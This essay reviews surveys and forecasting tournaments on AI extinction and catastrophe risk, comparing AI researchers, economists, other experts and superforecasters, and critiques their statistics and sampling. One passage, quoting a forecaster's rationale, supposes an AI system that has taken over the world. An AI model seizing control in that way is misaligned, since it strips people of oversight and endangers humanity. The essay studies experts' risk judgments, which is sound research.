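"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" compared risk estimates by seniority. At least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome was given by 57.8% of all respondents, 59.0% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 56.3% of those with more than 10,000. This makes it less likely that Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors gave a low estimate merely because they were eminent, although the two surveys were ten years apart.

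Time in the field may matter slightly more than citations. The figure was 51.4% among people with at least ten years in their current field and 48.0% among those with at least twenty. Older researchers may have seen more predictions about AI fail, or started out with different views. Grace and colleagues concluded that seniority had little effect overall, and they don't report how many people were in each of these groups.

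The region of a respondent's first degree made a larger difference when AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median was 10% among people with a first degree from Asia and 5% among those with one from Europe or North America. On a separate question about how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be in the long run, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% for every region.

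Only the question about long-run effects required respondents to assume that the machines would exist. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the others did, so they might have rated extinction as more likely because, like Ana in the example of Ana and Ben, they thought the machines were more likely to arrive. This can explain only part of the gap, because two of the three versions of the extinction question set no deadline, and 11 years should make little difference to whether something ever happens.

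The gap could also be smaller than it looks. Between 41% and 51% of all respondents gave extinction at least a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question. If many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, a group's median can double when only a few more people in every hundred choose 10%. Grace and colleagues don't report regional means, which would help show how far apart the groups are.

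### Surveys since 2024

More recent surveys have reached thousands of AI researchers, but their headline results concern the whole field. AI Impacts announced the results of its 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement does not compare subfields. University College London ran a larger survey in the summer of 2024. Its 4,260 respondents disagreed about AI's effect on society, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

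Recent studies that divide people into groups tend to do so by workplace or topic. Saeri and colleagues recorded their experts' region, type of organisation and areas of expertise. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at a university and 4% at a leading AI company. The areas of expertise were types of risk, such as a lack of transparency in AI systems (selected by 60% of the experts) and failures of governance (57%). These categories don't identify an expert's discipline, since a lawyer and a computer scientist could both choose either one.

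Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Their disagreement was about how fast AI will advance, so it doesn't show that either group thinks alignment is harder. It also isn't clearly a disagreement between disciplines, because university and company researchers often have the same training.

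In the latest survey, which is about policy, more than half of the AI researchers who took part want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Three years earlier, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may have become more worried, but the questions are too different to measure any change. Someone might also want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks, even if they think alignment is fairly easy.

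### Philosophers and cognitive scientists

Surveys provide much less evidence on philosophers and cognitive scientists than on AI researchers. The few in Müller and Bostrom's survey answered the same four questions as everyone else, none of which was about how hard alignment would be.

Even a breakdown of their answers would be imprecise. If half of the 20 philosophers had given existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance, the margin of error on that share would be about 22 percentage points in either direction. For the 14 psychologists and cognitive scientists, it would be about 26 points. These margins assume a random sample, but people who attend AI conferences are not a random sample of their fields. A researcher would need nearly 400 randomly chosen philosophers to estimate the share to within five points.

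Few of the people who forecast the consequences of high-level machine intelligence were cognitive scientists, which is odd because many of the AI specialists surveyed thought cognitive science would be central to building it. When Müller and Bostrom asked in 2012 which approaches might contribute most, cognitive science was the most popular choice, at 48%. Artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, got 40%.

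The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote speech in Thessaloniki, refused to take part. He told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time, and that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". If other sceptical philosophers also stayed away, the conference's estimate of 18% may be too high. But Dreyfus was objecting to the idea that superintelligent machines would arrive soon, and someone who agrees with him could still think such machines would be very hard to align.

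## AI, nuclear and biology experts in one forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate, to forecast the same dangers to humanity. Specialists in different fields gave similar estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They differed more from superforecasters than from each other, with the superforecasters' median estimate about an eighth of the AI experts'.

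### Who took part and what they did

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT's release. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons, 12 in biological risk and 9 in climate, and the other 15 were general experts who study long-run threats to humanity. Analysts sorted the experts by publications and work history, not by degrees.

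In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as one of its main concerns.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the four stages:

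1. Everyone made their own forecasts alone.
2. Participants joined an online team of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. They discussed the questions and could then revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. The two sides debated, and each person could revise again.
4. Teams saw the forecasts and arguments of other teams, and members had a last chance to revise.

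Each team also wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments for high and low forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for good rationales. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

For questions about 2024 and 2030, the organisers could promise prizes for accuracy and pay them when the answers were known. Answers for 2100 would come too late for that, so for distant dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Suppose a participant, Femi, thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The organisers can also ask him what the other superforecasters and experts will say. If he predicts 0.5% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts, they can score those predictions as soon as everyone has answered.

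Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain why this should encourage people to look for the truth. If Femi expects the others to study the question carefully, his best guide to what they will conclude is the evidence that bears on the right answer. The method fails if everyone can do well with less effort, for instance by agreeing on an answer beforehand. To prevent this, the designers assign forecasters at random to separate teams and set rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive.

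People could still use a well-known number as an easy guess. According to a reader's comment on Hadshar's summary of the AI results, the background material for the question on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The tournament also differed from the original proposal, in which highly accurate forecasters predict only one another, because they also had to predict the experts, whom the organisers had chosen for their knowledge.

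### Four groups, two levels of worry

The table shows each group's median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Experts on other risks, mainly nuclear and biological | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |

The intervals show how precisely the tournament measured each group's median, not how much members of a group disagreed or how unsure each person was.

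All three expert intervals overlap, and the median for nuclear and biological experts is well inside the interval for AI experts. But only 29 AI experts answered this question, and the top of their interval is twenty times the bottom. The tournament would probably have missed a difference even if AI experts as a whole were a few times more or less worried than the other specialists. The overlap is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that years of work on AI give people a distinctive view of its dangers.

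The superforecasters' interval lies entirely below those of the general experts and the specialists in other risks. It overlaps slightly with the AI experts' interval, between 0.49% and 0.75%, mainly because the AI experts' median is so imprecise. Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

The experts may have given similar answers because they came from similar social circles. A nuclear specialist who volunteers for a long tournament on human extinction, and who may have attended effective altruism meetups, probably isn't typical of the field. The similar answers are therefore weaker evidence about the experts' fields than they seem.

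Forecasts about other dangers suggest that the gap between experts and superforecasters is not unique to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Two possible explanations require no special knowledge of AI. Some people may see the world as more fragile in general, or they may expect AI to make the other dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a virus.

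Specialists in other dangers were also more worried about their own subject than the superforecasters were. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI, the experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, partly because both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Clancy reports that the median domain expert put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 10.25%, while the median superforecaster put it at 4%.

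### Extinction is a high bar

The medians in the table don't measure how hard each group thinks alignment is. Many of the arguments for low estimates in the teams' rationales were about the practical difficulty of killing nearly everyone. Hadshar quotes one rationale based on the fact that around ten thousand people are thought to live in uncontacted groups, which don't depend on the rest of civilisation. An AI system that had taken over the world might have no reason to hunt them down. A forecaster who accepts this argument could expect alignment to fail completely and still put the probability of extinction well below 1%.

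The question about catastrophe avoids most of this problem because its threshold is the death of 10% of humanity. The AI experts' median estimate by 2100 was 12%, about six times the superforecasters' 2.13%. For extinction, the experts' estimate was eight times as high, so disagreement about how easily people could be wiped out explains at most a small part of the gap. The organisers did not ask about a world in which most people survive but AI systems are permanently in control, which would have been closer to a question about alignment.

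### Assuming advanced AI arrives

If the two groups disagreed only about whether highly capable AI would arrive, as Ana and Ben do, their estimates would match once everyone assumed that it would.

The organisers asked about this in a survey after the tournament, which 78 superforecasters and up to 23 AI experts answered. In one version, respondents had to assume that by 2070 there is AGI, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform society just as deeply. In another, they had to assume "transformative AI", defined by a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous record.

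| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The top row differs from the tournament medians of 0.38% and 3% because it includes only people who answered the later survey.

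If AGI is assumed to arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median more than quadruples and the AI experts' median triples. The experts' estimate is still six times as high, so different expectations about whether AGI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement. They account for a factor of roughly 1.5 in the ninefold gap in the top row, and different views of what happens if AGI does arrive account for the remaining factor of roughly 6.

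However, the later survey question was about the probability of "human extinction" and did not specify AI as the cause. In the main tournament, the median superforecaster had already given a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median domain expert 6%. The medians in the second row are exactly the same, although respondents were supposed to assume AGI. Most of them probably took the question to be about AI, but some of the rise from the top row could come from including other causes. On either reading, the experts' median is six times the superforecasters'.

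The arrival date could also explain more of the gap than the second row suggests. Two forecasters can both assume that AGI arrives "by 2070", but one who expects it in 2035 leaves 65 years for a disaster before 2100, while one who expects it in 2068 leaves only 32. This difference matters less if the deadline for the disaster moves to 2200, and the superforecasters' median then triples while the experts' rises by only a percentage point. In the main tournament, the relative gap was also smaller for later dates, with the AI experts' median for extinction falling from about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 to 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon AI could become deadly, and less of it about whether it ever will.

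AI experts' estimate by 2100 was half as high for transformative AI as for AGI, while superforecasters gave the same estimate for both. The experts may have thought that AI could produce very fast growth without being able to do everything people do, and that such systems would be less dangerous. But there were only about twenty experts, so a few unusual answers could also explain the difference.

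### Disagreement within the groups

Forecasts varied far more within each group than the medians did between groups. Most AI experts' estimates for 2100 lay between about one in a thousand and near certainty, but two were much lower. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate was around 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that 7 of the 163 people who forecast extinction from AI gave it a probability of exactly zero.

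Extreme ratios like these exaggerate the practical disagreement, because a forecaster who enters one in a billion and another who enters one in a trillion would probably make the same decisions. People also have little practice with such small probabilities. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. But the range among AI experts, from 0.1% to nearly 100%, matters a great deal, and knowing that someone is an AI expert gives only a rough idea of their forecast.

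Despite the low estimates, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity.

### Why debate changed so few minds

The organisers put experts and superforecasters on the same teams partly so they could learn from each other. Participants could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds, even among the most active. The institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and most kept their views.

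In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing the evidence. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence for what they already believed, especially on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

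That pattern is also compatible with honest disagreement. Two people can read the same recent results and expect similar progress over the next two years, but hold different theories about what happens when machines become more capable than people. Their forecasts would then diverge most at long range, even if neither ignored evidence. If participants did favour evidence for their own side, both the superforecasters and the worried experts could have done so.

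Some participants blamed the format. In remarks quoted under Hadshar's summary, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey complained that the discussion had to cover 59 questions and brought little benefit after the first couple of weeks. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as when unaligned AGI would become dangerous. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, as it had been in earlier decades, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why this time might be different.

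Others who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described slow exchanges in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the details of the question. Another commenter wrote that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, which would have left fewer experts to make their case. But poor discussion can't be the only reason for the lack of agreement, because a smaller follow-up project with much more intensive debate also produced little agreement.

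People who haven't thought much about AI risk may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The audience was quite unlike the superforecasters, since they had chosen to come and their median estimate was already 50% before the event. Most superforecasters had also spent little time on existential risk before the tournament, but their estimates hardly changed over months of argument.

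### The people who predicted others best

Participants who did well at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of every risk. The table shows forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, comparing everyone who answered with the top fifth of scorers in each group.

| Group | Everyone's median | Top fifth's median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |
| AI experts | 3% (29 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |

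We should give more weight to these lower numbers if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the distant future. Hadshar cites evidence that such people tend to be accurate about the near future, but nobody knows whether this holds for events decades away. The experts' figure also comes from only five people.

A low estimate could improve someone's score even if it were wrong. People often assume that others think much as they do. An AI expert who puts the risk of extinction at 0.3% and makes this assumption will predict the superforecasters' median almost perfectly, while a colleague who puts it at 20% and does the same will miss both groups by a wide margin. Karger and Rosenberg's team found that very worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts, which fits this explanation.

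Superforecasters as a group scored higher than the experts on reciprocal scoring, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small group, and many of them have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may know how other superforecasters think without knowing more about AI.

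## Computer scientists, economists and policy experts on one panel

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff the same questions about AI. The four groups gave very similar forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, although the panel is too small to rule out modest differences between them. The groups could agree on these forecasts and still disagree about how hard alignment is.

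### Who is on the panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025, and the institute plans to survey it about once a month for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues describe the first three surveys. In all, 339 experts completed at least one.

| Group | Experts | Where the institute mainly looked for them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited AI authors, and authors of top-rated papers at leading AI conferences |
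| Economists | 68 | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of US economists, and economics conferences on AI |
| Industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading AI models, and staff of well-funded AI companies |
| Policy staff | 119 | Research staff at think tanks and other organisations that work on AI policy |

About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions and took the median expert 44 minutes. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and gives prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. It also sets out in advance how it will determine the correct answers, which makes them harder to dispute later.

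Of the four groups, computer science and economics are academic fields, while industry and policy are places to work. Many people in the industry group probably trained as computer scientists. Among experts with citation data, the median was 9,100 citations in the industry group and 7,100 in the computer science group. The policy group includes staff from Brookings, RAND and similar organisations, who could have studied, for example, law, economics or computer science. Of the six possible comparisons between groups, only the one between computer scientists and economists is clearly between two fields.

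We may not learn much about the average economist even from that pair, because the institute mostly looked for economists who had published on AI or technology, or had attended conferences about AI.

### Is 32 out of 408 just chance?

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 14 questions where it was clear which answers meant faster progress. For example, they asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide and how much of the country's electricity AI would use. Many questions covered several dates, and some asked for a low, middle and high estimate for each date, so the 14 questions produced 68 forecasts. Comparing six pairs of groups on each forecast gives 408 comparisons.

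Murphy and colleagues used a Mann-Whitney test for each comparison, which checks whether one group tends to give higher answers than the other. Of the 408 differences, 32 (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level, which they describe as similar to what chance would produce.

That is slightly generous. If the groups didn't differ at all, about 5% of the comparisons, or 20, would still come out as significant by luck. If the 408 tests were independent, the standard deviation of that number would be:

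√(408 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4

The actual count of 32 is about 2.6 standard deviations above 20, and a count that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

But the tests aren't independent. One question was about the share of sales of newly approved drugs that would come from drugs AI helped to discover. It covered three dates, with three estimates for each, and accounts for 54 of the 408 comparisons. An economist who doubts that AI will matter much to drug sales in 2030 will probably have similar doubts about 2040, so a few unusually sceptical economists on the panel could produce many significant results.

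If all the forecasts from the same question were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be about 10, and 32 would be only 1.2 standard deviations above the expected number, which luck could easily explain. The forecasts aren't that closely correlated, but the pairs also share groups, so an unusual sample of economists affects three of the six pairs. The count of 32 is therefore weak evidence of some real differences, and it's compatible with there being none.

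Researchers could check this by randomly shuffling the group labels among the experts, counting the significant results, and repeating the process thousands of times. Shuffling removes any real connection between group and forecast but keeps the connections between answers to different questions. The counts would show how often chance alone produces 32 or more significant results.

### How large a gap could the panel miss?

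Two groups can hold different views without a test finding the difference, especially if the groups are small. To measure the size of a gap, Murphy and colleagues use Cliff's delta, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other:

δ = P(A's answer is higher than B's) − P(A's answer is lower than B's)

Here A is a randomly chosen member of the first group and B is a randomly chosen member of the second. The result is 0 if neither group tends to answer higher, and 1 if everyone in the first group answers higher than everyone in the second.

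For example, suppose three computer scientists answer a question with 15%, 25% and 40%, and three economists answer it with 10%, 20% and 30%. Of the nine possible pairs of one computer scientist and one economist, the computer scientist's answer is higher in six and lower in three, so δ = (6 − 3) / 9 = 0.33.

The second survey had 63 computer scientists, 57 industry staff, 60 economists and 97 policy staff, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). With about 60 people in each of two groups, the measured delta must be above roughly 0.21 to be significant. A test would detect a real gap of about 0.3 four times out of five. The table gives approximate chances of detection for several sizes of gap, with examples from elsewhere in the panel.

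| Real gap (δ) | A gap of this size on the panel | Chance of finding it with 60 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Experts and superforecasters, across all 68 forecasts | 15% |
| 0.16 | Experts and the public, across all 68 forecasts | 33% |
| 0.26 | Experts and the public on driverless cars in 2030 | 69% |
| 0.30 | No example | 81% |
| 0.37 | Experts and superforecasters on driverless cars in 2030 | 94% |

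A test could miss gaps large enough to matter. The median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 12%. If economists and computer scientists disagreed by that much, a single comparison would miss the difference about three times in ten. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between subgroups of experts have less statistical power than those between all the experts and another group.

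If every pair of groups differed by 0.16, as experts and the public do on average, about a third of the 408 comparisons, or around 135, should have been significant. Only 32 were, so we can be fairly confident that the four groups don't all differ from one another by that much.

Smaller gaps are harder to rule out. If industry staff consistently expected faster progress than economists (δ = 0.09), with the other two groups halfway between them, a rough calculation suggests that about 32 results would be significant. That gap would be nearly as large as the average gap between experts and superforecasters, whom Murphy and colleagues describe as largely in agreement.

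Any gap between the groups is small compared with the disagreement between individual experts. A quarter of the experts predicted that AI-discovered drugs would make up at least half of new drug sales in 2040, and another quarter predicted 10% or less. Knowing an expert's group would barely help you guess which of these predictions they made.

If economists and computer scientists expect similar AI progress, any difference in their risk estimates is easier to interpret. Unlike the difference between Ana and Ben, a large one would probably come from different views of what happens after that progress.

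### A prediction of votes, reported as a probability

One question in the first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, pointed out that experts had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

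The two numbers can easily differ. Suppose an expert thinks there's a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her average forecast of the vote for "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another expert could also predict 26% because they expect the panel to be divided whatever happens.

The institute corrected its wording and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But some experts may have given their own probability for that scenario without noticing the difference. The institute asked about votes because it can count them in 2030 and score everyone's predictions.

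This affects only a few of the 408 comparisons, so it hardly changes the finding that the groups make similar forecasts. But it makes the 23% a poor measure of how likely experts think rapid progress is.

### Economists and AI staff on the same future

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked directly for the probability of each scenario. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took respondents about eight hours on average. Of the economists, 24 worked on AI, 43 worked more broadly on growth and technological change, and 2 were especially well known. The sample therefore includes more economists who don't study AI than the panel's recruitment methods would suggest.

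The three scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030. In the slow one, it can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

Economists gave the slow scenario 39% on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They were no more sceptical than AI industry and policy staff. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario between 16.8% and 60%, compared with 16.5% to 60% for the middle half of the AI group. Superforecasters were slightly more doubtful, giving the slow scenario 45% on average.

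Larger differences appeared when everyone had to assume rapid progress. The table gives median forecasts for around 2050.

| If AI progress is rapid | Economists | AI industry and policy staff |
|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment rate | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income | $100,000 | $95,000 |

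The AI staff expected faster growth, but also more unemployment and a smaller share of output for workers. Superforecasters were closer to the economists on growth, at 4%. In their written explanations for not expecting a greater change, the economists most often said that new technologies take decades to spread, citing electricity and personal computers. Some pointed to limits on energy and computer chips.

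One would expect these reasons from people who study how economies absorb new technology, so their training may have played a part. But the study included only 52 AI staff, and it weighted the economists' answers to match the people it had invited but did not weight the AI staff's. Karger and colleagues also found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them.

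### Do they disagree about progress or about its effects?

Two economists can give different growth forecasts because they disagree about AI or because they disagree about economics. Greta and Hamid might both expect 4% growth if AI progress is rapid, but Greta might think rapid progress is much less likely than Hamid does. Or they might agree that rapid progress has a 14% chance, while Greta expects it to bring 3% growth and Hamid expects 7%.

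The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. To test this, Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts into one distribution and divided its variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are, into four parts.

| Source of variance | Growth around 2030 | Growth around 2050 | Labour force around 2050 |
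|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about what happens at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about what happens at a given level of AI progress | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from people's uncertainty about their own forecasts. The rest comes from disagreement between people, almost all of it about how AI progress will affect the economy. For economic growth around 2030, disagreement about these effects accounts for over fifty times as much variance as disagreement about AI progress itself.

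That ratio exaggerates the difference. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios because economists gave a full range of forecasts only for rapid progress and for the future overall. If Greta expects slow progress and Hamid expects moderate progress, the calculation counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. However, the median economist's growth forecast for 2030 was only 0.6 percentage points higher with moderate progress than with slow. Disagreement over these two scenarios probably explains no more than about a tenth of what the calculation attributes to effects.

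A related problem is that each scenario covers many abilities, from writing software to doing housework, so two people who assume rapid progress may imagine quite different machines. Karger and colleagues mention this but think it had little influence, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

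A later comparison supports their conclusion. Members of LEAP who answered similar questions in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the people in this study did, but made much the same economic forecasts.

The result may not carry over to other questions. Disagreement about AI progress has little effect on these forecasts partly because economists think progress makes only a modest difference to growth. If they expected rapid progress to multiply growth by ten, the same disagreement would affect the forecasts much more.

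### Forecasts of catastrophe

The speed of AI progress makes a larger difference to the panel's forecasts of catastrophe. In its ninth survey (Wave 9), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median probability given to an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for all experts together. An overall median of 10% could come from four groups with medians near 10%, or from economists with a median of 4% and policy staff with a median of 20%. We can't tell which is true from the first three surveys, because people who agree on how many cars will be driverless in 2030 may still disagree on whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

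Comparing the groups' answers for rapid progress would come closer to testing views on alignment than anything in the first three surveys, because everyone was told to assume similar advances in AI. The answers for slow progress are harder to interpret because the scenario ends in 2030. An expert could assume slow progress until then and still expect highly capable AI by 2045, so some of the 2% may reflect different views on when such AI will arrive.

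Even the answers for rapid progress would include harms that don't involve misalignment. The survey also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. Both can happen without misalignment, for example if an aligned system is not good enough at its job.

The median expert gave this smaller disaster a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Superforecasters had been far less worried than AI experts about extinction in the 2022 tournament, so people can apparently be sceptical of extinction without thinking AI is safe. In their written reasons for Wave 9, forecasters disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe could reach 10% of the population, and some thought earlier accidents would lead governments to step in first.

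The survey also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some forecasters gave AI a large share because they expected it to play a part in almost every kind of disaster. An expert who counts an engineered pandemic as an AI catastrophe because the attackers used a chatbot will attribute more of the risk to AI than one who doesn't, even if they agree about how hard alignment is.

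Most of the panel's surveys have covered other subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the previous survey covered when AGI would arrive, what might delay it, and how AI would affect American society, including people's relationships and creativity.

### What do economists think about catastrophe?

The economists in Wave 9 gave estimates of catastrophe, but the institute's summary combines them with everyone else's. Other surveys of economists have focused on the economy. The Clark Center, which regularly polls leading US economists, has asked whether AI will substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. Karger and colleagues asked about growth, work, inequality and government policy. Existential risk came up only in some written explanations, as one of several things that might reduce growth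 if progress is rapid.

We can still combine the two 2026 studies to see how much economists' views on AI progress would affect their estimates of catastrophe. Suppose every economist accepted the panel's median estimates, a 10% risk by 2100 if progress is rapid and a 2% risk otherwise. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. An economist who gave it 6.7% would put the overall risk at about 2.5%, and one who gave it 20% would put it at 3.6%.

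That difference is small compared with the range among AI experts in the 2022 tournament, most of whom gave extinction a probability between 0.1% and nearly 100%. If economists disagree about catastrophe anywhere near as much, most of their disagreement must be about what highly capable AI would do rather than how soon it will arrive. That would include disagreement about how hard alignment is and how much damage a misaligned system could cause before people stopped it.

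## Who becomes an expert and who answers

Surveys of two fields can give different results even if people in both fields hold the same views about AI. Each respondent has chosen a field, chosen a topic or an employer within it, and decided to reply. Worried people may be more or less likely than others to make each of these choices, so selection can raise or lower a group's risk estimate. This effect is easiest to see in the choice of topic, because people who work on AI safety give much higher estimates than other AI researchers.

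### What selection does to a percentage

Suppose 10% of the people in a field are concerned about AI, meaning they put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. A researcher sends a survey to 1,000 people in the field. Of the 100 who are concerned, 30% reply, giving 30 answers. Of the other 900, 12% reply, giving 108. Concerned people wrote 30 of the 138 answers, so the researcher reports that about 22% of the field is concerned.

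In a second field, 10% of people are also concerned, but they are no more likely to reply than anyone else, so 10% of respondents are concerned. The survey makes the first field look twice as concerned as the second, although the true share is the same in both.

If *c* is the share of the field that is concerned, the general formula is:

Concerned share of respondents = (*c* × response rate of the concerned) / (*c* × response rate of the concerned + (1 − *c*) × response rate of the rest)

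The same rule is simpler in odds, the number of concerned people for each unconcerned one:

Odds among respondents = odds in the field × (response rate of the concerned / response rate of the rest)

In the first field, the odds that someone is concerned are 1 to 9. Concerned people are 2.5 times as likely to reply as others, so the odds among respondents are 2.5 to 9, which is again 22%.

Earlier choices work in the same way, and their ratios multiply. For example, concerned students might be half as likely as others to go into AI, concerned AI researchers three times as likely to work on a certain topic, and concerned people who work on it twice as likely to answer a survey about it. The combined ratio would be 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3, so if 10% of students were concerned, 25% of respondents would be, even if nobody changed their mind.

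### Choosing a field

People who think intelligent machines would be wonderful are the most likely to study AI, and they lower the field's average estimate of risk. People who think such machines are impossible will probably study something else. Their absence raises the average, because they would put the risk near zero. People who think the machines would be dangerous could stay away from AI or join the field to make it safer. So we can't tell from first principles whether people's choice of field raises or lowers its average estimate.

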